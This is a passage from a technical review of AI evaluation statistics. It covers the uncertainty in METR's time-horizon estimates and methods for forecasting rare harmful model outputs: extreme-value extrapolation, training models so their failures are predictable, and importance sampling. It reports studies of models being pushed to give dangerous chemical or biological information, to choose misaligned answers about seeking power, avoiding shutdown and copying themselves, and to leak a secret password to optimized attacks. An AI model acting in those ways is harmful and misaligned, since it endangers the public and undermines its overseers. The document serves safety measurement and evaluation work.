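METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which comes entirely from resampling the existing tasks and attempts, supports this view. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, whereas switching between reasonable curves changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.5.

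A handful of tasks can have a large effect on a model's time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, so METR checked whether the results changed when it used only the private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. On one of them, the success rate had risen from 0% for the previous model, Opus 4.5, to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorization. Opus 4.6 seems to do particularly well on optimization problems such as the RE-Bench tasks, but METR suspects that the drop just reflects how sensitive horizons are to a few tasks.

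Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are probably too high on average, since unusually high values in noisy data tend to be partly due to chance. This would inflate 50% horizons that are close to the lengths of the suite's longest tasks. Noise lowers 80% horizons, because some long tasks are recorded as short and models unexpectedly fail them.

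METR estimated the size of the effect using SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). METR added more random noise to the task lengths at several levels, refitted the curve to 200 simulated data sets at each level, and extended the trend back to zero noise. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6. Its unadjusted horizons are calculated from METR's adjusted figures and percentage changes.

| Method | 50% horizon, unadjusted | 50% horizon, noise-adjusted | 80% horizon, unadjusted | 80% horizon, noise-adjusted |
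|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |
| Local regression | not available | not available | 1 h 7 min | 1 h 23 min |

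The adjustment brings the four 50% horizons much closer together, at 6.8 to 7.9 hours. The common-slope figure hardly changes, which is another reason to prefer that version. But the extrapolation is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 50% horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. In a simpler check, capping all recorded task lengths at 8 hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%.

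Other kinds of work give very different horizons. METR says in its January post that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. Resampling the software tasks cannot reveal such a difference, even if it produces a wide interval.

### Horizons at 99% success

A developer who wants to hand work to an agent without checking the results needs far more than 50% reliability. The formula can also give a horizon for 99% or 99.9% reliability, but those horizons depend much more on the shape of the curve.

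Suppose an AI model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, which is close to METR's standard fit for Opus 4.6. Its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) = 1.19 hours, or 71 minutes. A Weibull curve has the form exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ is a scale and κ a shape parameter. To match the logistic curve at 50% and 80%, it must satisfy

(12/λ)^κ = −ln 0.5 = 0.693 and (1.19/λ)^κ = −ln 0.8 = 0.223.

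Dividing the first equation by the second gives κ ≈ 0.49, and then λ ≈ 25.3 hours. The two curves imply the following horizons:

| Success rate | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121 hours | 67 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 95% | 5.3 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

Between 1 minute and 30 hours, the two predicted success rates differ by at most about 3 percentage points. At 1 minute they are 98.1% and 97.3%, and an evaluator would need over 2,000 independent one-minute tasks to have a good chance of telling them apart. But the 99% horizons differ by a factor of 2.6, and the 99.9% horizons by a factor of 6. With METR's reliability ceiling of 99.5%, there would be no 99.9% horizon.

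An independent analysis from January 2026 fitted both curves to METR's data. By the Bayesian information criterion, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic for another seven, while the logistic fitted slightly better in a joint model of all of them. The two curves gave almost the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, but at the highest success rates the Weibull horizons were 10 to 100 times shorter. The gap was smaller in the worked example because its curves were made to agree at two points.

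If κ is 1, the risk of failure per unit of task length is constant, as in radioactive decay. If κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. The best AI models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, compared with about 0.37 for people, which the analysis interpreted as a sign that people correct their errors better. But the data include only each task's length and outcome, not when an attempt went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, also produces a κ below 1, because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures. A low κ may therefore reflect variation in task difficulty rather than the agent's behaviour during a task.

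METR does not publish 99% horizons. In its January post, METR estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole current suite contains. This fits the earlier rule that if n trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

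### A typical task or a random one

Critics have also questioned what the 80% horizon means. A February 2026 Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data modeled each task's difficulty as depending partly on its length and partly on a random component. The random component was so large that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

An 80% horizon can then mean either the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly drawn task of that length. The two horizons are equal at 50%, but at 80% the random-task horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. In the reanalysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical-task horizon was 21 minutes and its random-task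 horizon was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. According to the reanalysis, the random-task horizon is the one that matters in practice, and METR's figure was closer to the typical-task horizon.

A METR researcher replied that METR instead measures the random-task horizon. METR fits its curve to the results of every task near a given length, easy and hard, and never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of that length, so it could not compute a typical-task horizon. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave a typical-task horizon of about 110 minutes and a random-task horizon of 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. The reanalysis author then withdrew the claim that METR measures the typical-task horizon, but doubted that it measures the random-task horizon either, because METR does not explicitly average over the random differences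 in difficulty.

METR's argument is stronger. The success rate on a random task of a given length is the average over tasks of that length, and a curve fitted to pooled results estimates that average directly. Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon the same way. The logistic curve could still have the wrong shape around 80%. But METR also ran a local regression, which makes no assumption about how difficulties are spread, and it gave an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes for Opus 4.6, close to the 70 minutes from the logistic curve. If the true figure were ten times shorter, the local regression should show it.

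A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random-task definition is correct and had used it in his own Bayesian model. His 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's, rather than many times shorter. He suggested that the difference came from how the reanalysis treated tasks without measured human times, which rely on experts' estimates. These estimates are noisy, and the reanalysis counted their errors as real differences in difficulty, which widens the spread of difficulty and shortens the random-task horizon. He had calculated his horizons using only tasks with measured times, which he recalled included only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks.

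The spread in difficulty cannot explain the whole gap in the reanalysis either. Its effect would be greatest if the model always solved tasks below some difficulty and never solved those above it. Even then, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of 4.7, the random-task horizon would be 4.7^0.84, or 3.7, times shorter than the typical-task horizon, while the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 26-fold. The reanalysis also let the slope vary between tasks, which probably accounts for much of the rest, since the failure rate on a task with a very shallow slope stays high even when the task is short.

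### Growth trends that agree about the past

Most readers of METR's chart care more about the trend than about any one model. In its January post, METR estimated that time horizons double every six to seven months over the long run. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, interprets the later data as roughly tenfold growth per year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Starting from 12 hours, two years of growth would give a horizon of 1,200 hours at the faster rate and 108 hours at the slower rate.

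The shape of the trend is also uncertain. The Bayesian reanalysis fitted a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and a curve that levels off to ability over time, on a scale where a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. Their expected log predictive densities, the measure of held-out fit used earlier for vulnerability scanners, differed by at most about 6 units, and their squared errors were practically identical. Their forecasts differed greatly, however, because the curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month of work, while the other three always reach it eventually.

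The METR researcher objected that the reanalysis had left out models from before 2023, and expected the alternatives to fit the full record since 2019 less well. When the author added the older models, the four scores differed by only about 3 units. METR reports on its web page that an exponential trend fits much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. This does not settle which curve fits best, because METR's linear alternative, a horizon that grows by the same number of minutes each year, is not one of the four curves in the reanalysis. METR also rejects a trend that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. But such a curve looks exponential at first, so the lack of a slowdown is weak evidence of when one might come.

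Errors in the level of the horizon affect forecast dates much less than errors in its trend. If every horizon is too high by a factor of two, an exponential forecast is early by one doubling time, or about four to seven months. In one scenario in the reanalysis, switching from typical to random tasks delayed the forecast date for reaching a 125-year horizon by only about 0.9 years, although the two 80% horizons differed by an order of magnitude. By contrast, METR notes that the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI timelines, depend heavily on how fast the growth in horizons accelerates. Changing that parameter moves the date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

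### The latest horizons

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, gives the model's 80% horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November and reported evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. It adds tasks with much longer estimated human times and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need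 judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

Longer tasks can constrain the right-hand side of the curve, which was poorly constrained for strong models. They may also change the curve's shape. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising linearly with log length beyond the current range. There could be another flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, which a linear model would not reveal.

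Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons on everyday research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through the middle of these two ranges has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The November essay also gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests, and one of 9 minutes for Google. It calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer.

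Part of that gap may come from how people estimate task lengths. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and according to the essay, an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Much of the rest probably comes from messier tasks, which have less clear goals and results that are harder to check. A 33-fold or 41-fold gap is far larger than the 1.5-fold and 2-fold differences between METR's curves, so fitting a better curve to the same 228 tasks would not close it.

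## Forecasting the worst responses in a deployment

METR's estimates become unreliable where its suite has too few long tasks, and safety tests similarly have too few queries. An evaluator can send a model a few hundred or a few thousand queries before release, but a widely used model answers billions a day, and the riskiest of those will probably be much riskier than any in the test. The beta-binomial forecasts described earlier cover only further attempts at the same queries, so forecasting responses to new ones requires a model of how risk varies across queries.

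Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared two such models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. In their main experiments, they used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so the deployment differs from the test only in size.

### A score for near misses

If a model refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test, the pass/fail results give only an upper bound on its failure rate, about 3 in 500. They don't distinguish a request the model would comply with once in 50 tries from one it would comply with once in a billion. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that one sampled response shows the behaviour of concern. These probabilities show how close the model came to failing, even if no response in the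 test was harmful.

They convert the elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has −1.53, 50% has 0.37 and 99% has 4.60. The score rises with p and can take any real value, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Researchers can use the scores to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries of a deployment. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response when the model answers each query once. The aggregate risk can be high even if every query has a low elicitation probability. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 1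 in 100,000.

### A normal curve or a straight line

The simpler method fits a normal curve to all the test scores and uses it to estimate the extremes. Jones and colleagues call it the log-normal method, because −log p is log-normal if ψ is normal. The mean and standard deviation are calculated from every test query, including the many with practically no chance of producing the behaviour.

Their preferred method uses only the ten highest scores. It relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three distributions, whatever the distribution of the draws. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, which applies when the upper tail falls off roughly exponentially. (The tail index, covered in the next section, determines which of the three applies.) Its cumulative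 form is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)).

For large x, ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β) is small, so 1 − exp(−ε) is close to ε. The probability that the maximum exceeds x is therefore about exp(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in x. The same holds for single scores, because the chance that the highest of many scores exceeds a very high x is about the number of scores times the chance that a given score does, and taking logarithms turns that multiplication into a shift of the line.

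Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. In the upper tail,

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print the last formula with the opposite sign for b, which looks like a mistake. They estimate a and b by fitting a least-squares line to the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at or above each one. Converting Q(n) back to a probability shows that −log p is proportional to n^(1/a), so −log p falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

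The theory does not guarantee that elicitation scores have a Gumbel-type tail. Jones and colleagues argue for one by analogy with training, where a language model's loss, also a negative log probability, falls as a power law in the amount of computation. They expect a similar law for searching through more queries, since that is also a kind of optimization. This argument is only heuristic, and the forecasts' accuracy is better evidence. The theory also gives no reason to reject the normal curve, since the maximum of normal scores tends towards a Gumbel distribution too. The two methods differ in which test scores they use, and in whether they extrapolate the log of the tail probability as a downward-bending curve or a straight line.

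### One forecast in numbers

Suppose a test has 1,000 queries, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is 0.1% and the highest is 1%, with scores of −1.93 and −1.53. The line through them has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.58. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −(11.51 − 15.58)/(−5.68) = −0.72, and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(0.72)), or about 13%. The power law gives the same answer more simply. The value of −log p is 6.9 at one query in 100 and 4.6 at one in 1,000, so each tenfold increase in rarity divides it by 1.5. At one in 100,000 it is about 2.05, which again gives a probability of about 13%.

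Now suppose that all 1,000 scores have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.459. The normal curve with those values agrees closely with the line within the range of the test:

| Quantity | Straight line | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that 1 query in 100 exceeds | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Probability that 1 query in 1,000 exceeds | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Probability that 1 query in 10,000 exceeds | 4.6% | 2.6% |
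| Probability that 1 query in 100,000 exceeds | 13% | 5.9% |
| Share of queries above 10% | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 840,000 |
| Share of queries above 50% | 1 in 47 million | 1 in 9 trillion |

The forecasts for the riskiest of 100,000 queries differ by a factor of 2.2. The forecasts for the share of queries above 10% differ by a factor of 16, and those for the share above 50% differ by a factor of almost 200,000.

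Frequencies differ so much more because they fall steeply as the threshold rises. Around p = 10%, raising a score by 0.1 raises the elicitation probability by about a quarter, while raising the threshold by 0.1 divides the frequency by 1.8 on the line and by almost 3 on the normal curve. Around p = 50%, the same step changes the probability by only 7% but divides the normal curve's frequency by 5. A small error in the scores therefore distorts the frequency of dangerous queries far more than the worst-query risk, especially at high thresholds.

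### How the two methods did

Jones and colleagues tested both methods on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a language model without safety training wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers then measured how likely four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, were to produce one specific sentence containing the harmful information, or a key word in that sentence. Measuring this probability takes one calculation per query instead of thousands of samples, but it misses every other wording of the same information.

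A second set of experiments, on misaligned actions, used 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and multiple-choice questions about a model seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose the misaligned answer.

The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

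| Forecast | Straight line | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Harmful information: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst system prompt, single questions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: worst system prompt, sets of ten questions | 0.10 | 0.14 |
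| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for the better method. The errors varied widely, with 72% of the line's forecasts within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably matter little in practice. All the average errors were below 2 percentage points, and it makes no difference to a developer whether a sentence has a probability of 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁶. The errors for misaligned actions are much smaller, partly because the worst probabilities there are large, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

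The direction of the errors matters more for safety. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, while the normal curve did so in 72%, and its underestimates tended to be larger. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk about half the time, so the line tends to overestimate it.

For behaviour frequency, the line was typically off by a factor of 6 and the normal curve by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. The normal curve's error rose from 3.3 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 4.0 with 1,000, while the line's fell slightly. The normal curve probably got worse because Jones and colleagues forecast only behaviours rarer than one in the number of test queries, so larger tests left only behaviours further out in the tail. When they averaged the forecasts from many random test sets, the line's error halved to 0.4 but the normal curve's stayed at about 3.5. Much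 of the line's error therefore comes from the particular queries in the test, whereas the normal curve's is mostly a bias that more tests would not remove.

In some settings the two methods did about equally well. With 100 test queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the error for the worst query was 2.15 with the line and 2.10 with the normal curve. The top ten scores out of 100 make up a tenth of the distribution, which may reach too close to the middle for a tail approximation. With 1,000 test queries, the line's error fell to 1.3, while the normal curve's barely changed. The methods were also close when each system prompt's score combined its answers to ten questions. The line had slightly lower logarithmic error, and the normal curve had slightly lower absolute error, at 6 percentage points compared with 7. Combining ten answers may bring the scores closer to a normal distribution, although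 the paper does not test this.

A smaller experiment used real responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 to 500 samples per query. The line's average error for the worst query was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 orders of magnitude for the assumption that the deployment would be no worse than the test. The normal curve could not be fitted because too many queries had no harmful samples and therefore no measurable score.

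Jones and colleagues also used the line to decide how an evaluator with a fixed budget should generate attack queries to find the single most effective one. The evaluator can have a cheap model write many queries or an expensive model write fewer. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

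These experiments tested forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, which they call only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. This is optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six powers of ten, twice as many as their longest tested forecast, and the line is still fitted to only ten points. The method also gives no error bars and does not account for attackers who adapt their queries to the model.

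### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically where the line's errors come from. For the highest score in a deployment, they show that

forecast − actual score = T + C − G + remainder,

where T is sampling noise, C comes from curvature in the tail and G from types of input that the test missed. They measure each term in units of the tail's slope, meaning the rise in score when queries become e (about 2.7) times rarer. An error of one unit is like forecasting for a deployment 2.7 times too large.

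The noise term arises because the method assumes that exactly i/(m + 1) of all queries reach the i-th highest of m test scores, while the true share varies from test to test. In slope units, this term has the same distribution for every model, and it usually makes the forecast too high. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times larger than the test, the forecast is too high by 1.5 units on average, as if the deployment were 4.6 times its actual size. This bias grows as the line is extrapolated further, which probably explains much of the overestimation in its forecasts for harmful information.

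If the fitted slope in the worked example is the true one, one unit equals 1/5.68, or 0.18, in score. A bias of 1.5 units would then turn a true value of about 7% into the forecast of 13%.

Changing the plotting positions can remove the forecast's bias but not its noise. For a test of 44 inputs and a deployment of 891, the root-mean-square noise is 3.2 units, equivalent to a factor of 25 in deployment size. No forecast that uses only the ten highest scores, and shifts and scales with them, can reduce this noise below about 2.3 units. Part of the noise comes from chance in which queries the deployment contains.

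The curvature term depends on the model and the risk score. A straight line predicts scores that are too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, as a normal tail is, and too low if it is heavier. Fitting more than ten scores reduces the noise but brings in data from nearer the middle, where the tail may not yet be straight. On one risk score from real chat logs, fitting 500 scores instead of 10 raised the average error from 1.1 units to 6.7.

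The third term is the most dangerous because it always lowers the forecast. Suppose one type of query is far riskier than the rest and makes up 0.1% of queries. A deployment of 100,000 queries will contain about 100 of them, but a test of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores may lie on a perfect line that describes only the common queries. No fit test can detect that the risky type is missing, and a better formula would not help if scores on the common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

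### Toxic prompts from real users

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the line on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They computed the risk score from the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. They tried eleven open models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with 44 test prompts.

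For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size with the largest underestimate, the actual highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently harder or easier to forecast. In the Gemma 3 family, this factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

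This is weaker evidence against the method than it appears, because the factors come from the deployment size at which each model did worst, and a test of 44 prompts is less than half the size of the smallest that Jones and colleagues used. On other scores from the same chat logs, such as response length and a classifier's toxicity rating, forecasts for 50,000 prompts based on 5,000 were mostly too high. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that these scores level off near an upper limit beyond the range of the test, but a follow-up check did not confirm this.

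Even for offensive first words, the direction of the error changed with the size of the test. For the smallest Qwen3 model and deployments ten times the size of the test, the average error was −2.5 units with 1,000 test prompts, +0.4 with 5,000 and +3.4 with 25,000. The last figure is less reliable because the simulated deployment of 250,000 prompts was larger than the pool it came from. An evaluator cannot assume that the line will overestimate risk for a new behaviour, even if it did so for dangerous chemicals.

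### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Since the shape of the tail depends on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the formula. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the highest test scores, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

Their main experiment is a game in which a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, has a secret password and instructions never to reveal it. Specially optimized attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. The experiment is designed to make the original forecast too low, because these attacks are usually missing from the 44 test prompts but present among the 891 deployment prompts.

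Minimizing the forecast error alone is risky because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run with a fixed split, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore uses a score to adjust the model only when doing so would lower that score.

With this restriction, training for predictability cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error about 8 times smaller. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecasts each cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Training for predictability also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a second experiment, where an agent crosses a grid with rare traps, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while training the agent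 to score better reduced it by a factor of 15. When both forecasts were also statistically corrected, the reduction was a factor of 52 with training for predictability and 26 with training to score better.

Much of the improvement in the password game seems to come from squeezing the highest scores closer together, which shrinks every error. In a harder version of the game, the main method reduced the squared error by a factor of 185. After Schwarzer and Niekum rescaled the scores to undo the squeezing, the factor was 0.2, meaning the method had made the forecast worse. They point out that a forecast improved by squeezing is still a better forecast, and that rescaling the scores differently would change the factor.

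A gentler version limits both the squeezing and the changes to individual scores. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on toxic prompts. This roughly halves the typical error, which is much less impressive than the headline result. Most of the gain remained after the rescaling, and forecasts improved for 33 of 40 groups of new toxic prompts. The trained models still answered ordinary questions normally, but in the first attempts on toxic prompts, the main method had left models whose replies mostly consisted of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence.

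The approach has so far worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly with risk scores based on a single word. Training against a score can make it a worse measure of risk, for instance if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

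A more basic limit is that the training data must include the rare inputs, so the method does not protect against a type of query that nobody thought to include. A developer with enough examples of a dangerous type of query to train on could usually test the model on them directly. Schwarzer and Niekum expect their method to be most useful when developers need many forecasts from small tests of similar inputs.

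### Making rare events common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolating the tail. The evaluator samples from a different distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the change. Let f(x) be a model's probability of giving response x to some query, g(x) the probability under an altered version of the model, and h(x) equal 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is

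Σ f(x)·h(x) = Σ g(x)·[f(x)/g(x)]·h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the altered model, with each harmful response counted as f(x)/g(x) and each harmless one as zero. Suppose half of the altered model's responses are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, an evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful responses. With 500 from the altered model, about 250 would be harmful, and if they all had the same weight, the estimate would have a standard error of about 4% of its value.

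In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this to 313 harmful queries and five open models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response, 1.6% of the queries led to a harmful response, but after 10,000 samples per query, 74% had done so at least once. The researchers built less safe versions of each model and chose the settings expected to give the most precise estimates. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

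That comparison provides little evidence about much rarer responses. When harmful responses have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 brute-force samples contain one on average and none 37% of the time, so they cannot confirm smaller estimates. The estimates also depend on the automatic judge used to classify responses as harmful.

Importance sampling relies on the assumption that the altered model covers the original model's failures, rather than on an assumed tail shape. Formally, every response that the original model could give must also be possible under the altered one, which Angell and colleagues can guarantee by mixing the original model into the altered one. But a possible response may still almost never appear in 1,000 samples. If half of the original model's harmful responses are of a kind that the altered model hardly ever gives, the estimate will usually be about half the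 true value, and nothing in the samples will show the error. Importance sampling can therefore miss a type of failure, much as the straight line does, although a deliberately unsafe model is more likely to produce it.

The same idea works on queries. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a model produces one specific token (a word or part of a word) when prompts come from an artificial distribution. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the study compared importance sampling with extrapolation from distributions fitted to the model's logits, the raw numbers from which it calculates the probability of each token. Extrapolation can use ordinary prompts, but the shape of the fitted distribution must hold far beyond the data. Importance sampling doesn't assume a shape, but the evaluator must find prompts that produce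 the token and know how much more often they appear in the sample than in the original distribution. The evaluator can calculate this for an artificial distribution but not for real users' messages, because nobody has a formula for how those are distributed.

Importance sampling also requires the evaluator to cause many failures on purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly because causing severe failures may be dangerous. This concern is stronger for an agent that can act on real systems than for a chatbot whose harmful text stays in a laboratory.

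Accurate estimates for tested queries may not hold for untested ones. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, even without any intent to attack the model, could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. They therefore applied extreme-value theory to their estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on new queries. Importance sampling gave them better scores to extrapolate from, but extrapolating to new queries again depends on the shape of the tail.

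## Measuring the tail shape of toxicity scores

By fitting a straight line to the highest scores, Jones and colleagues assumed that the tail thins out exponentially. Researchers can instead use the data to estimate how fast it thins out, usually by calculating the tail index. Two AI models with the same average score and CVaR could have different tail indices. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Luca Zhou (2026) tested whether the tail index distinguishes language models in an ordinary toxicity test. He found that it did not, although a less careful analysis could have mistaken three of the intermediate results for discoveries.

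### The generalized Pareto distribution

To estimate a tail index, an evaluator chooses a high threshold u, such as the score that 5% of responses exceed, and keeps only the scores above it. Let y be the amount by which a score exceeds u. For a high enough threshold, these exceedances approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution under broad conditions. The share of them larger than y is then

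(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale and ξ is the tail index. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. A positive index gives a power law, which falls more slowly than any exponential. A negative index gives a tail that ends at y = −σ/ξ.

Small differences in the index matter far from the threshold. The share of exceedances that are more than ten scale units above the threshold is 1 in 22,000 if the index is 0 and 1 in 1,024 if it is 0.1. If the index is −0.1, no score exceeds that level.

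Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off between bias and variance, as *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) notes, much like choosing how many top scores to fit with the straight line. If the formula holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold u + a, because the share of those scores that exceed it by more than y is

[(1 + ξ(a + y)/σ) / (1 + ξa/σ)]^(−1/ξ) = (1 + ξy/(σ + ξa))^(−1/ξ).

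The scale changes but the index does not, so estimates from different thresholds should agree apart from noise.

### Earlier claims about tails

Zhou's hypothesis builds on two earlier papers. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) ranks models by their worst results without estimating a tail index. It calculates each model's CVaR for the worst 1% of responses, the worst 2%, and so on up to 100%. One model dominates another if it does at least as well at every percentage. Often neither model in a pair dominates, so the ranking depends on how far each pair departs from dominance.

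On 5,000 instruction-following tasks, with eight quality metrics combined into one score, Flan-T5 ranked sixth of twelve models by mean win rate and last by dominance. Mean win rate counts how often a model beats the others and ignores the margin. Dominance and a plain average both take the margin into account, but the paper does not rank the models by plain average, so the result does not show how much information the tail adds to the average. Zhou also cites the paper for a disagreement with mean win rate on toxicity, but the paper's toxicity tables do not include a mean win rate ranking. In those tables, replacing CVaR with the standard deviation changed the order of some models.

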